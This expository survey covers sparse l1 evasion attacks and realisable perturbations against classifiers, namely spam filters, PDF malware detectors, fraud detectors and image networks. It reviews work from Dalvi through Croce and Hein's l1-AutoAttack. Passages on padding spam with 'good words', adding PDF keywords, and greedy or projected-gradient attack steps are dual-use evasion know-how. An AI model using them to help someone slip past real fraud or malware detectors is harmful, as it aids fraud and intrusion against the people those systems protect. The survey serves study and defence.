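# Sparse l1 attacks and realisable adversarial perturbations in tabular and security settings

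## Evasion attacks and the question of what an attacker can change

An evasion attack is a change to an input that makes a trained classifier mislabel it. The attack happens at test time, after training, so the attacker can alter the input but not the classifier. For example, a spammer may add harmless words to an email until the spam filter passes it, or a fraudster may adjust a payment until the fraud detector accepts it. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, which studies these attacks and the defences against them, call the altered input an adversarial example.

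The best-known adversarial examples are photographs with noise too faint to see. Attackers of spam filters, malware detectors, fraud detectors and credit-scoring systems face different constraints. Each change takes effort or money, some changes are impossible, and the result must still work, so a spam email must still sell something and a malicious program must still run. Researchers try to capture these constraints with sparse attacks, which change few features (possibly by a lot), and with realisable perturbations, which are feature changes that the attacker can bring about and that correspond to a real, working object.

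A feature is one measured property of an object, such as the number of times an email contains the word "free". The classifier takes as input a feature vector, which lists the values of all the features, and the feature space is the set of all possible feature vectors. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) writes the classifier as a score f(x) between 0 and 1, with a positive label (fraud, say) when the score exceeds 1/2. The attacker starts from a vector x with one label and looks for a vector x′ with the other. When the features are numbers, the perturbation is the difference δ = x′ − x. The budget, usually written ε, is the maximum total size or cost of the attacker's changes.

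### Four sizes for one change

A budget for the perturbation δ requires a way to measure its size. Suppose a spam filter counts how often four words appear. One spammer removes three occurrences of "free" and adds four of "meeting", which gives δ = (−3, 4, 0, 0). Another makes smaller edits to all four counts, which gives δ = (−2, 2, 2, 1).

| Measure | Definition | (−3, 4, 0, 0) | (−2, 2, 2, 1) |
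|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | number of changed features | 2 | 4 |
| l1 | sum of absolute changes | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7 |
| l2 | Euclidean length | √(9 + 16) = 5 | √13 ≈ 3.6 |
| l-infinity | largest single change | 4 | 2 |

These edits have the same l1 size. A cap of 4 on the l2 size forbids the concentrated edit and permits the spread-out one, while a cap of 2 on the l0 size does the opposite. Choosing a measure therefore means making an assumption about what the attacker finds easy. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes image attacks bounded in l2 or l-infinity as changing every pixel slightly, which produces a faint blur. An l1 bound gives a sparse attack, which changes a few pixels a great deal and looks like salt-and-pepper noise.

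### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

The size of the change is one part of a threat model, which describes the attacker a defender plans for. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) divides this description into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker pushes the classifier's score as far towards "legitimate" as the budget permits, rather than stopping once the input is misclassified. If an input only just crosses the decision boundary, the defender can catch it by moving the threshold slightly.

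An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the features, the type of classifier and its trained parameters, to black-box, where the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the output. An attacker between these extremes can collect similar data, train a substitute classifier and attack that. Complete ignorance is less common than the term "black-box" implies. Biggio and Roli give the example of a malware detector that monitors what a program does when it runs. Inserting code that never executes would not affect this detector, so the attacker has to know at least what kind of features it uses.

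Capability covers the changes the attacker can make, and it is where the application matters most. Biggio and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files whose features were counts of keywords, each marking a type of embedded object. Removing an object tends to corrupt the file, but adding one is easy because the format lets anyone append a new version of the document. They therefore allowed counts to rise but not fall, and set the budget in l1, which here equals the number of added keywords. With the detector tuned to raise false alarms on 0.5% of legitimate files, a white-box attacker almost always got past a linear support vector machine (a classifier that compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold) after 5 to 10 additions. An attacker who had only a substitute classifier, trained on 100 files, did slightly worse. Biggio and colleagues considered it straightforward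 to build a PDF with the desired counts, but warned that other features are much harder to turn back into an actual input.

### The price of a changed word

Biggio's group was working in a tradition, dating from 2004, of assigning costs to an attacker's changes. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Each change of a feature from one value to another has its own cost, and the cost of an attack is the sum of these. Getting a spam email past the filter earns the adversary a fixed gain. The adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that flips the label, the "minimum cost camouflage", and makes them only if their total cost is less than the gain, so a spammer will leave an email unchanged if evading the filter would ruin the sales pitch.

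Dalvi and colleagues attacked naive Bayes, which was then the standard spam filter. It scores each word by how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores on a logarithmic scale and compares the total with a threshold. The adversary has to bring the total below the threshold with as little change as possible, where some changes may count more than others. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard in general, but Dalvi and colleagues could solve it to any desired precision by rounding the scores and using dynamic programming. When all added words count equally, the adversary can simply add the word with the lowest score first, then the next lowest, until the total falls below the threshold.

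The test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails sent to the list. The spammer gained 20 points for each spam email that got through and lost 1 point for each word added, so the spammer could add up to 20 words without a net loss. Naive Bayes missed 94 of the 481 spam emails before the attack and all of them after it. It missed 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms.

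A classifier designed to anticipate the word-adding strategy missed only 93 spam messages, but the test favoured it, because it was given the adversary's costs and the adversary did not know that the classifier had adapted. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides take turns adapting, they never reached a stable outcome. Words typical of legitimate mail became signs of spam once spammers added them, so spammers stopped using them, and the words became signs of legitimate mail again.

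The adversary in this model also knows the filter's parameters, which few spammers do. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, made this objection and replaced the knowledge with queries: the attacker sends test messages and sees which ones the filter blocks. They asked how cheaply such an attacker could evade the filter, with cost defined as

cost(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − bᵢ|

where b is the email that the spammer would most like to send and aᵢ is the price of moving feature i away from it. Deleting the product's name would have a high price, deleting most other words a low one. The formula is an l1 distance with weights. If every price is 1 and every feature records only whether a word is present, it counts the changed words, and the l0 and l1 sizes coincide.

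For that yes-or-no case Lowd and Meek gave a simple search. It starts from a legitimate message, which differs from the ideal spam in many words, and tries to undo one difference at a time or to replace two differences with one, keeping every step that the filter still passes. They proved that when no such step remains, the message costs at most twice the minimum. In practice the search did better. Against two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, the median cost was between 10 and 34 words, depending on the filter and on the spammer's word list, and no result cost more than 1.5 times the minimum. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000. (These figures leave out the 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against the other filter in which the search could not find a starting point.)

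In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a companion paper from the same year, Lowd and Meek studied a cruder attack, in which the spammer appends one list of "good" words to every message. Random dictionary words backfired because spammers had already been padding their emails with them, and the filters had learned to associate them with spam. Words frequent in ordinary English text but rare in spam worked much better. By their estimate, 112 such words would get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, and 149 would do the same against a maximum entropy filter, a linear model trained to separate the two classes directly. With test queries, the numbers fell to 29 and 9, but finding each list took more than 60,000 queries.

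Whether an attack justifies the test emails it needs depends on how many messages the spammer can then deliver. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 test emails would be reasonable if 10 million messages then got through, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. The one defence they found to work was frequent retraining, which in a preliminary test restored both filters to roughly their original accuracy. This defence depends on retraining faster than spammers can find new words, which Lowd and Meek say they hope is possible.

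### Imperceptibility, and a payment of $201

The field then turned to images. Biggio and Roli recount that around 2013 two groups developed much the same attack for different reasons. Both followed the classifier's gradient (the direction in which its score changes fastest). Biggio and Roli's group wanted to evade spam and malware detectors, while Szegedy and colleagues were studying what deep networks respond to in a picture and searched for the smallest change that altered the label. Szegedy's group expected objects or backgrounds to change visibly, but the changes were almost invisible, and this surprising result made adversarial examples famous.

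Later work limited the attacker to small changes. In the usual formulation, the attacker maximises the classifier's error subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, where p selects one of the measures in the table above and ε is small. A person looking at an image changed this little notices nothing, and the true label stays the same, since a cat with a little noise on it is still a cat. Kireev and colleagues write that the older formulation in terms of cost was "largely abandoned".

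Biggio and Roli consider the focus on minimal changes a misconception even for images, at least where security is the concern. The smallest successful change shows how sensitive a classifier is, but an attacker who can change more will do so. Biggio and Roli therefore prefer to plot accuracy as the maximum change allowed to the attacker increases.

In tabular data, it is hard even to say which changes are small. Kireev and colleagues imagine a fraud detector with two features, the payment amount and the device that sent it. The fraudster starts with $200 from an Android phone. There is no image to inspect, so nobody can judge by eye whether changing the amount to $201 or switching to an iPhone is imperceptible. The norms do not help either, because they depend on how the table encodes the features. If Android is coded as 0 and iPhone as 1, the switch has an l1 size of 1, the same as adding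 a dollar. If the amount is recorded in cents, adding a dollar has an l1 size of 100, although the fraud is the same.

Even an agreed definition of imperceptibility might still exclude the attacks that matter. If a fraudster gets past the detector by raising the payment from $200 to $2,000, the change is very perceptible and makes the fraud much more profitable. A small bound isn't needed to preserve the true label either, because the payment is fraudulent at both amounts. Kireev and colleagues drop the requirement that the true label stay the same and count any feasible change within the attacker's budget as a threat.

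Some researchers have tried to make imperceptibility a workable criterion for tabular data. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) proposes a definition and reports attacks that rarely fail and score as less perceptible than those of earlier methods. Its example is a bank customer applying for a loan, which is a sensible choice because a loan officer may well read the application. However, *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) still found no comprehensive definition in the literature and proposed seven properties to characterise imperceptibility. If the concern is that a reviewer will catch the fraud, the risk of getting caught can be counted directly as an expected loss.

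*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that work claiming to be about security should give at least one sufficiently motivating example of a situation where its attack rules apply. It is hard to think of such an example for a small l2 ball around a payment record. A fraudster's actual limits are different. For example, getting an iPhone costs money, and a payment amount cannot be negative.

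A model of this attacker therefore needs to account for the effort each change takes and to allow only changes the attacker can make to a real object. A model can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other. The PDF attack stays within the file format by only letting keyword counts increase, but it treats every added keyword as equal effort, whether the attacker has to insert a comment or a whole new page.

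## Why an l1 cost leads to changes in few features

Consider a toy fraud detector that scores each payment on four features: account history, amount, device reputation and time of day. The score is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and the detector flags any payment that scores above 0. A unit move in the fraudster's favour lowers the score by 4 for account history, 2 for amount, 2 for device reputation and 1 for time of day. A fraudster whose payment scores 2 therefore needs moves that satisfy

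4δ₁ + 2δ₂ + 2δ₃ + δ₄ = 2

where each δ counts movement in the direction that lowers the score. Many combinations would work, and which one is smallest depends on how the fraudster measures size.

### The smallest change under three measures

Under l1, a unit of movement counts the same in every feature. A unit lowers the score by 4 in account history and by at most 2 in any other feature. To lower the score by 2, the fraudster should therefore move only account history, by 2/4 = 0.5. Getting any part of that reduction from another feature would take at least twice as much movement for that part.

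Under l2, the fraudster can make a smaller change by moving two features. Moving account history by 0.4 and the amount by 0.2 also lowers the score by 2, but the Euclidean length falls from 0.5 to about 0.45. Because the moves combine through their squares, a small move in a second feature adds very little length once the first has moved. The smallest change moves all four features in proportion to their weights. The weights have a Euclidean length of √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 5, so this change has length 2/5 = 0.4.

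The l-infinity norm measures only the largest change to any feature. If account history changes by some amount, the other features can change by the same amount without increasing the norm. Changing every feature by t lowers the score by 9t, so a drop of 2 requires t = 2/9, or about 0.222.

| Measure minimised | History | Amount | Device | Time of day | l1 size | l2 size | l-infinity size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
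| l1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| l2 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| l-infinity | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.889 | 0.444 | 0.222 |

The same reasoning works for any linear score g with weights w. The smallest change that brings g to zero has size |g| / max|wᵢ| in l1, |g| / √(Σwᵢ²) in l2 and |g| / Σ|wᵢ| in l-infinity.

### Dual norms and the corners of the l1 ball

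Each of these formulas divides the score by the dual norm of the weights. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) defines the dual norm as the largest value of w·δ over all perturbations of size at most 1. In other words, it is the most that an attacker can change the score per unit of budget. The dual of l1 is l-infinity, the dual of l-infinity is l1, and l2 is its own dual. (A defender who expects l1 attacks therefore wants the largest weight to be small.)

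*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the general version, which it credits to Melachrinoudis (1997). If the attacker measures size in lp, with p at least 1, the distance to the boundary is |g| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For l1 the proof takes one line:

|w·δ| ≤ Σ|wᵢ||δᵢ| ≤ max|wᵢ| × Σ|δᵢ|

The change in the score cannot exceed the largest weight times the l1 size of the perturbation, and moving only the feature with the largest weight reaches this limit. Hölder's inequality extends the argument to the other norms.

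Plotting only account history and amount shows why the l1 answer is sparse. The changes that bring the score to zero lie on the line 4δ₁ + 2δ₂ = 2, which crosses the axes at 0.5 for history and 1 for amount. The changes with l1 size up to r form a diamond around the origin, with its corners on the axes. As r grows from zero, the diamond first touches the line at the corner (0.5, 0), where only history has changed. The l2 version is a circle, which first touches the line between the axes, at (0.4, 0.2). The l-infinity version is a square with its corners on the diagonals, and it first touches the line at (1/3, 1/3), where both features have changed equally. With four features, the l1 ball has eight corners, one for an increase and one for a decrease in each feature.

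If two features share the largest weight, the diamond can also meet the line along a whole edge. Suppose account history had a weight of 2, like amount and device reputation. The fraudster could then move any one of the three by 1, or all three by a third each, at the same l1 size. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) points out that every such split is optimal. Its formula, which it says is also used in the attack library cleverhans, divides the move evenly between the tied features. So under an l1 cost, one of the optimal changes always alters a single feature, but an algorithm may return another that alters several.

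The choice of feature also depends on the units. If the detector's designer made the unit of amount three times as large, changing the amount by one unit would lower the score by 6, and the l1 attack would change the amount instead of the account history. The previous section's problem with dollars and cents is more serious under an l1 cost, because a change of units can move the entire perturbation to a different feature.

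### Paying for the amount of change or for the number of changes

An l0 cost counts the features an attacker changes, regardless of how far each one moves. In the toy detector, the attacker could bring the score to zero by moving account history by 0.5, the amount by 1, device reputation by 1 or the time of day by 2. Each change has an l0 size of 1, so an attacker with an l0 cost has no reason to prefer any of them, although their l1 sizes are 0.5, 1, 1 and 2.

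With yes-or-no features, such as the presence or absence of words in Lowd and Meek's work, the l1 and l0 sizes of a change are equal, which is probably why l1 is often said to count changed features. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) write that l1 represents the case where "the cost depends on the number of modified features". That is correct for the spam filter they tested, which recorded the presence or absence of 200 terms, but not for their detector of malicious PDF files, whose 114 features were keyword counts. Adding twenty copies of one keyword and adding one copy each of twenty keywords both have an l1 size of 20, but their l0 sizes are 1 and 20. An l1 budget limits the total number of copies added, regardless of how many different keywords are used.

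Demontis and colleagues reason that the attacker's best strategy is to insert as many copies of one keyword as possible, which they rightly call a sparse attack. The attack is sparse because the detector is linear and one keyword lowers the score the most per copy. Each copy adds the same amount to the l1 cost whether the attacker uses one keyword or several.

A fraudster could plausibly face either kind of cost. Buying a phone with a good reputation is a single expense, even if it greatly improves the device feature, so l0 describes it better. Waiting for an account to age adds to the cost every month, which is closer to l1.

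### l1 as a stand-in for the number of changes

Researchers who want to change the fewest features often minimise l1 instead of l0, because l0 is hard to minimise. The l0 size jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a feature changes and then stays flat, so an algorithm has no slope to follow. The l1 size is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. If the set of allowed changes is also convex, an algorithm that moves downhill cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

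Among convex functions, l1 comes closest to the count of changed features in a precise sense. If a single feature moves by t, with t between 0 and 1, the count is 0 at t = 0 and 1 everywhere else. A convex function that never exceeds the count is at most 0 at t = 0 and at most 1 at t = 1, so it is at most t in between. The absolute value equals t, so it is the largest such function on this range. *Convex Optimization without Projection Steps* (2011) states the result for whole vectors. If no entry is larger than 1 in size, l1 is the largest convex function that never exceeds the number of nonzero entries. If an entry is larger than 1, l1 can exceed the count. For example, when the fraudster moves only the time of day, by 2, l1 is 2 but the count is 1.

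*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) compares l1 with sums of other powers, Σ|δᵢ|ˢ. Powers below 1 encourage sparsity more strongly, but their sums are not convex and the resulting problem is still NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Powers above 1 give convex sums but do not promote sparsity. Only l1, where s = 1, is convex and also favours sparse solutions.

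An attacker can easily minimise l0 against a single linear score by changing the feature that can lower the score the most, then the next, until the score reaches zero. In *Sparse Approximation Over the Cube*, Bruckmeier, Hunkenschröder and Weismantel (2022) study a related problem, matching a set of linear equations as closely as possible when each variable is between 0 and 1 and only a limited number can be nonzero. With one equation, the l1 version has a solution that is also optimal for l0, but the l0 problem is already NP-hard with two.

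Limiting the number of features an attacker may change can make the attack hard to compute. Suppose each feature can lower a score by at most 1, the score must fall by 10, and the attacker may change only ten features. Each of the ten must then move all the way. Suppose also that another total in the record must come out at an exact figure, and that each feature contributes a different number to it. The attacker must now find ten numbers in a list that add up to a given sum, and for long lists of large numbers nobody knows an efficient method that always works. The l1 version avoids this search because it lets features move partway. If it has a solution, it has one with at most two features partway and at most eleven changed in total.

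Changing one extra feature matters little, but attackers can't count on the l1 solution being that close to the minimum in general. *On the Hardness of the L_1-L_2 Regularization Problem* (2024) notes that the l1 version gives the exact l0 answer only under certain conditions, and that checking these conditions may be NP-hard. A successful attack found by minimising l1 therefore shows that changing that many features is enough, but usually doesn't show that changing fewer would fail.

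### Edited words and faint noise

Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, recommend l1 if the attacker finds it more convenient to change a few features a lot than to change most of them slightly, and l2 otherwise. Demontis and colleagues illustrate the difference by altering a handwritten "9" so that a classifier reads it as an "8". Each image has 784 greyscale pixels. Their l1 budget of 2,000 would let the attacker switch about eight pixels from black to white (assuming the usual scale of 0 to 255). Their l2 budget of 250 would allow a change of about 9 levels in every pixel, which adds up to an l1 size of 7,000. The l1 attacks left visible marks on the digit, while the l2 attacks only blurred it slightly.

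An attacker who wants to hide the changes from a viewer would choose the blur. A spammer can't similarly change every word in an email by a thirtieth, because each edit replaces, adds or removes a whole word.

A practical way to choose between the measures is by the penalty an attacker faces for a first small change to one more feature. If the penalty is close to zero, as with faint noise over an image, l2 or l-infinity fits. If it is proportional to the size of the change, l1 fits. If the full penalty applies as soon as the feature changes at all, l0 fits. Attackers can rarely change a feature of a payment or email with almost no penalty, so l1 or l0 usually suits these settings better.

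### Curved boundaries and limited features

The result that one feature is enough assumes the score falls at a constant rate. In a nonlinear classifier, the gradient replaces the weights, and *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) shows that the dual-norm formula then holds only approximately, for small perturbations. Suppose that improving account history lowers the toy score at a rate of 4 for the first 0.25 units and at a rate of 1 after that. This is plausible, since a second year of good behaviour probably reassures a bank less than the first. The fraudster should now stop at 0.25, which lowers the score by 1, and move the amount by 0.5 to remove the rest. The smallest l1 change that works has grown from 0.5 to 0.75 and involves two features.

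Sparse attacks are more prone to this problem than dense ones. In the table above, the l1 answer has a Euclidean length of 0.5 against 0.4 for the l2 answer, so it ends up further from the point where the attacker measured the slopes. In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) approximated an image classifier's decision boundary by a flat surface near the image and computed a sparse change that they expected to cross the boundary in one step. In many cases, the change carried the image out of the region where the boundary was flat, and the classifier kept its original label.

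The usual remedy is to measure the slopes again and take another step. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) repeats the linear calculation until the label changes, but does not guarantee the smallest possible change. If later steps pick different features, the total change also alters more features than any single step. For networks that are linear within separate regions of the feature space, an attacker could in principle find the smallest change by solving the problem in each region and keeping the smallest result. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) calls this infeasible because there are too many regions.

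Limits on how far features can move have a similar effect even when the score is linear. If account history can improve by only 0.3, the smallest l1 change that succeeds moves it by 0.3 and the amount by 0.4, for a total of 0.7. Moving the amount alone by 1 would change only one feature but has a larger l1 size, so minimising l1 size here doesn't minimise the number of features changed.

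## Algorithms that find sparse attacks

When account history can improve by only 0.3, the smallest l1 attack on the toy fraud detector (weights 4, 2, 2 and 1) uses the full 0.3 and then moves the amount by 0.4. Limits of 0.6 on the amount and 0.5 each on device reputation and time of day would not change this attack.

The same greedy rule works for any linear score. The attacker ranks the features by the size of their weights, moves the first to its limit, then the next, and stops when the score has fallen far enough or the budget has run out. Unless weights tie, any other plan spends budget on a feature with a smaller weight while one with a larger weight can still move, so shifting that budget to the larger weight would lower the score further. With a budget of 1, the fraudster would move account history by 0.3, the amount by 0.6 and device reputation by 0.1, which lowers the score by 2.6.

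Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, prove this rule for images, where every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1, and calculate how many values the best step changes. If the original values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each can move by half the range on average, so changing roughly 2ε values uses up a budget of ε. They prove that the expected number is at least (⌊3ε⌋ + 1)/2, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and the exact formula gives slightly more than 2ε for realistic budgets. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 values per image, and a common l1 budget for it is 12. With evenly spread values, the best step would then change about 25 of them, but values in real photographs aren't evenly spread, so the number varies from image to image.

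An attack on a linear score needs only this one step, but a neural network's slopes change as the input moves, so the attacker has to take many such steps.

### The elastic-net attack

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, introduced an early l1 attack on deep networks. Given an original input x₀ and a label that the attacker wants, it looks for the x that minimises

c·f(x) + β‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂²

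while keeping every value between 0 and 1. The function f is the network's highest score for any other label minus its score for the wanted label, and it stops falling once the wanted label leads by a chosen margin. The constant c sets how much success matters compared with the size of the change, and the attack tries nine values of it. The other two terms penalise the l1 size and the squared l2 size, a combination that statisticians call the elastic net. With β = 0 the formula reduces to Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack, one of the strongest attacks at the time.

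The l1 term has a kink at zero, which ordinary gradient methods handle badly. EAD therefore takes a gradient step on the other two terms and then shrinks the result. Any feature within β of its original value returns to that value, and every other feature moves β closer to its own. Suppose a gradient step moves the four toy features by 0.32, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.08, and β is 0.1. Shrinking leaves changes of 0.22, 0.06, 0.06 and 0, so the time of day returns to its original value. The next gradient step makes up for the shrinkage in features with steep slopes, while those with gentle slopes keep getting reset.

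A larger β gives a more concentrated attack. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, raising β from 0 to 0.01 cut the average l1 size from 22.6 to 13.6, while the average l2 size rose from 1.95 to 2.40 and the largest single change from 0.51 to 0.85. Every attack in this comparison still succeeded. Chen and colleagues also minimised the same formula with the optimiser from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which has no shrinking step, and the l1 size fell only from 22.5 to 22.3.

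They then compared EAD with earlier attacks, with β fixed at 0.001. The table gives the average l1 size of the successful attacks, each aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner (l2) | 22.5 | 13.6 | 232 |
| Iterative gradient method (l1 version) | 32.9 | 17.5 | 526 |
| EAD, keeping the result with the smallest l1 size | 14.1 | 6.1 | 41 |

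All of these attacks succeeded every time, except the iterative gradient method on ImageNet (a set of larger photographs), which succeeded 77% of the time. This method was nominally an l1 attack, but its changes had a larger l1 norm than those of the l2 attack. This is probably because it changes every pixel in proportion to the gradient at that pixel and uses the l1 norm only to set the step length, so its steps are dense.

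EAD also helps an attacker who has only a substitute classifier. Chen and colleagues computed attacks on an undefended MNIST network and tried them on a second network hardened by defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own predicted probabilities. Nearly 99% of the EAD attacks worked, compared with at most 88% of Carlini and Wagner's. But EAD takes a lot of computation, because it runs 1,000 iterations for each of the nine values of c.

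### Why the steepest l1 step makes little progress

Projected gradient descent needs less computation and is the standard method for l2 and l-infinity attacks. It takes a step in the direction that raises the classifier's error fastest, moves the result to the nearest point within the budget (the projection), and repeats. Under l1, however, the steepest step changes only the feature with the largest slope, as Tramèr and Boneh (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. An attack of 100 steps can therefore alter at most 100 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and each step requires another pass through the network to measure the slopes.

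Tramèr and Boneh's remedy is SLIDE (sparse l1 descent), which moves all the features with the steepest slopes at once, each by the same amount. At the usual setting of 1% of features, it changes about 31 values per step on CIFAR-10. It skips any feature already at its limit that the step would push past it. They report that SLIDE beat the version that moves one feature at a time and was competitive with EAD while using less computation.

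The projection keeps the final change sparse even though each step alters many features. Suppose a few steps have changed the toy features by 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a total of 1.1, and the budget is 0.7. Projecting onto the l1 ball shrinks every change by the same amount, stopping at zero. Here the amount is 0.1, which leaves 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.

However, account history can move by only 0.3. SLIDE clips to such limits after the projection, which gives 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 and leaves a seventh of the budget unused. Croce and Hein instead project onto the budget and the limits together. To find the nearest allowed point, their projection subtracts only about 0.067 from each move before applying the limits, which gives 0.3, 0.233, 0.133 and 0.033. This uses the whole budget and lowers the score by 1.97, compared with 1.8 after clipping.

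Croce and Hein prove that clipping afterwards never uses more of the budget than the exact projection and usually uses less, so the attack cannot reach part of the allowed region. The exact projection takes essentially the same time to compute and improved nearly every attack they tried it on, including SLIDE.

The best number of features to move per step also varies with the input and the slopes, while SLIDE uses a fixed share. Croce and Hein's attack, l1-APGD, starts by moving 20% of the features at each step, to explore quickly. At regular checkpoints, it resets the number of features per step to two-thirds of the number changed in the best perturbation found so far. The steps therefore become sparser as the search progresses, and towards the end they change around 2ε features on average, close to what the theory predicts.

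The attack adjusts its step length at the same checkpoints. If the number of features per step has hardly fallen, it shortens the steps. Otherwise it returns to the longest step and restarts from the best point found so far. The stronger version also starts with three times the real budget, then drops to twice, and uses the real budget only for the last 40% of its iterations. Croce and Hein reason that the best attacks lie on the low-dimensional edges of the allowed region, which are hard to reach from inside but easier to approach from a larger region that contains them. In their tests on two classifiers, even the simpler version did better with 25 steps than SLIDE did with 100.

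### Robustness that disappeared under stronger attacks

Testing a classifier with a weak attack overestimates its robust accuracy, the share of inputs it still classifies correctly under attack. To make such tests more reliable, Croce and Hein combined several attacks into l1-AutoAttack, which has no settings for the user to tune. It runs l1-APGD with two measures of error, FAB, which searches for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients because it tries random changes and keeps those that increase the error.

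Croce and Hein tested 12 classifiers on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with an l1 budget of 12. They had trained one of the classifiers against l1-APGD, and the others included classifiers published in 2020 and 2021 by Maini, Madaan, Kim, Xiao and their colleagues, and by Xu and Yang. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for seven of the 12.

| Classifier | No attack | EAD | SLIDE | l1-AutoAttack | Originally reported |
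|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | 87.1 | 63.3 | 65.9 | 60.3 | – |
| Madaan and colleagues | 82.0 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 51.9 | 55.0 |
| Maini and colleagues, version 1 | 84.6 | 50.0 | 52.3 | 46.8 | 54.0 |
| Maini and colleagues, version 2 | 82.1 | 50.1 | 51.7 | 46.5 | 53.0 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.4 | 34.4 | 22.5 | 16.9 | – |
| Kim and colleagues | 81.9 | 24.4 | 19.9 | 15.1 | 81.2 |
| Xu and Yang | 83.8 | 18.1 | 13.9 | 7.6 | 59.6 |

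The robust accuracy of Xu and Yang's classifier fell from 59.6% to 7.6%. The drop for Kim and colleagues' classifier was even larger, but Croce and Hein could not get the original and had to retrain it from the published code. For the other three classifiers with published figures, those figures were 3 to 7 points too high. Even with ten restarts, SLIDE left robust accuracy 3 to 11 points higher than l1-AutoAttack did across all 12 classifiers.

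Xiao and colleagues' classifier is a case of gradient masking, where successful attacks exist but following the gradients doesn't find them. ALMA, another gradient-based attack, only lowered its accuracy from 79.4% to 75.0%. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered it to 20.2%.

Tramèr and Boneh found one way that masking can arise. Their MNIST network, trained only against small l-infinity changes, had learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are 0, and nudging one slightly doesn't change the output, so its slope is zero. An l1 attacker can push a few pixels past the threshold, where they do affect the output, but a slope of zero gives an attack that follows slopes no sign that this would work. Another network, trained against l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks together, had the same weakness. It seemed to resist l1 and l2 attacks that followed slopes,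 but its accuracy was only 52% once Tramèr and Boneh added attacks that didn't use slopes.

An attack's success rate also depends on which library implements it. *AttackBench* (2024) compared different libraries' versions of the same attacks. Against one classifier, Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack succeeded 99.3% of the time in one library and 51.4% in another. A published robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the attack, the library and how long the attack ran.

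### How concentrated an l1 attack has to be

An l1 budget permits large changes to a few features but doesn't require them. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how much l1 attacks depend on large changes by capping the change to any single pixel value. They ran l1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN (which searches for the smallest successful change) on six combinations of data set and undefended classifier. For each of the 18 cases, they looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's original success.

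That cap never exceeded 32 of the 255 brightness levels. At the chosen caps, the largest single change typically fell by 80%, and the effective number of changed values nearly tripled. On one ImageNet classifier, a cap of only 4 levels reduced the success rate of l1-APGD from 89% to 85%. Under that cap, an attack that uses the full budget of 20 must change at least 1,275 values.

This fits the earlier point about ties. If many of an image's thousands of pixels have similar slopes, spreading the change across them weakens the attack only slightly. A fraud detector with a dozen features of very different weights probably gives the attacker fewer equally good options. But a successful attack within an l1 budget doesn't prove that an attacker could succeed by changing only a few features, so it's worth counting the changed features separately.

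Classifiers trained to resist attacks varied much more. Even the loosest cap, 64 levels, reduced l1-APGD's success by more than 5% against two classifiers trained on l-infinity attacks.

Shirian and colleagues also found signs that l1-APGD can still miss attacks. On another ImageNet classifier, it succeeded 63.5% of the time with no cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32 levels. The uncapped search must have missed some attacks, because every change allowed under the cap is also allowed without it. These tests used a single run of 100 steps. In a test on a different classifier, increasing the number of runs from one to five raised uncapped success from 88.7% to 92.4%.

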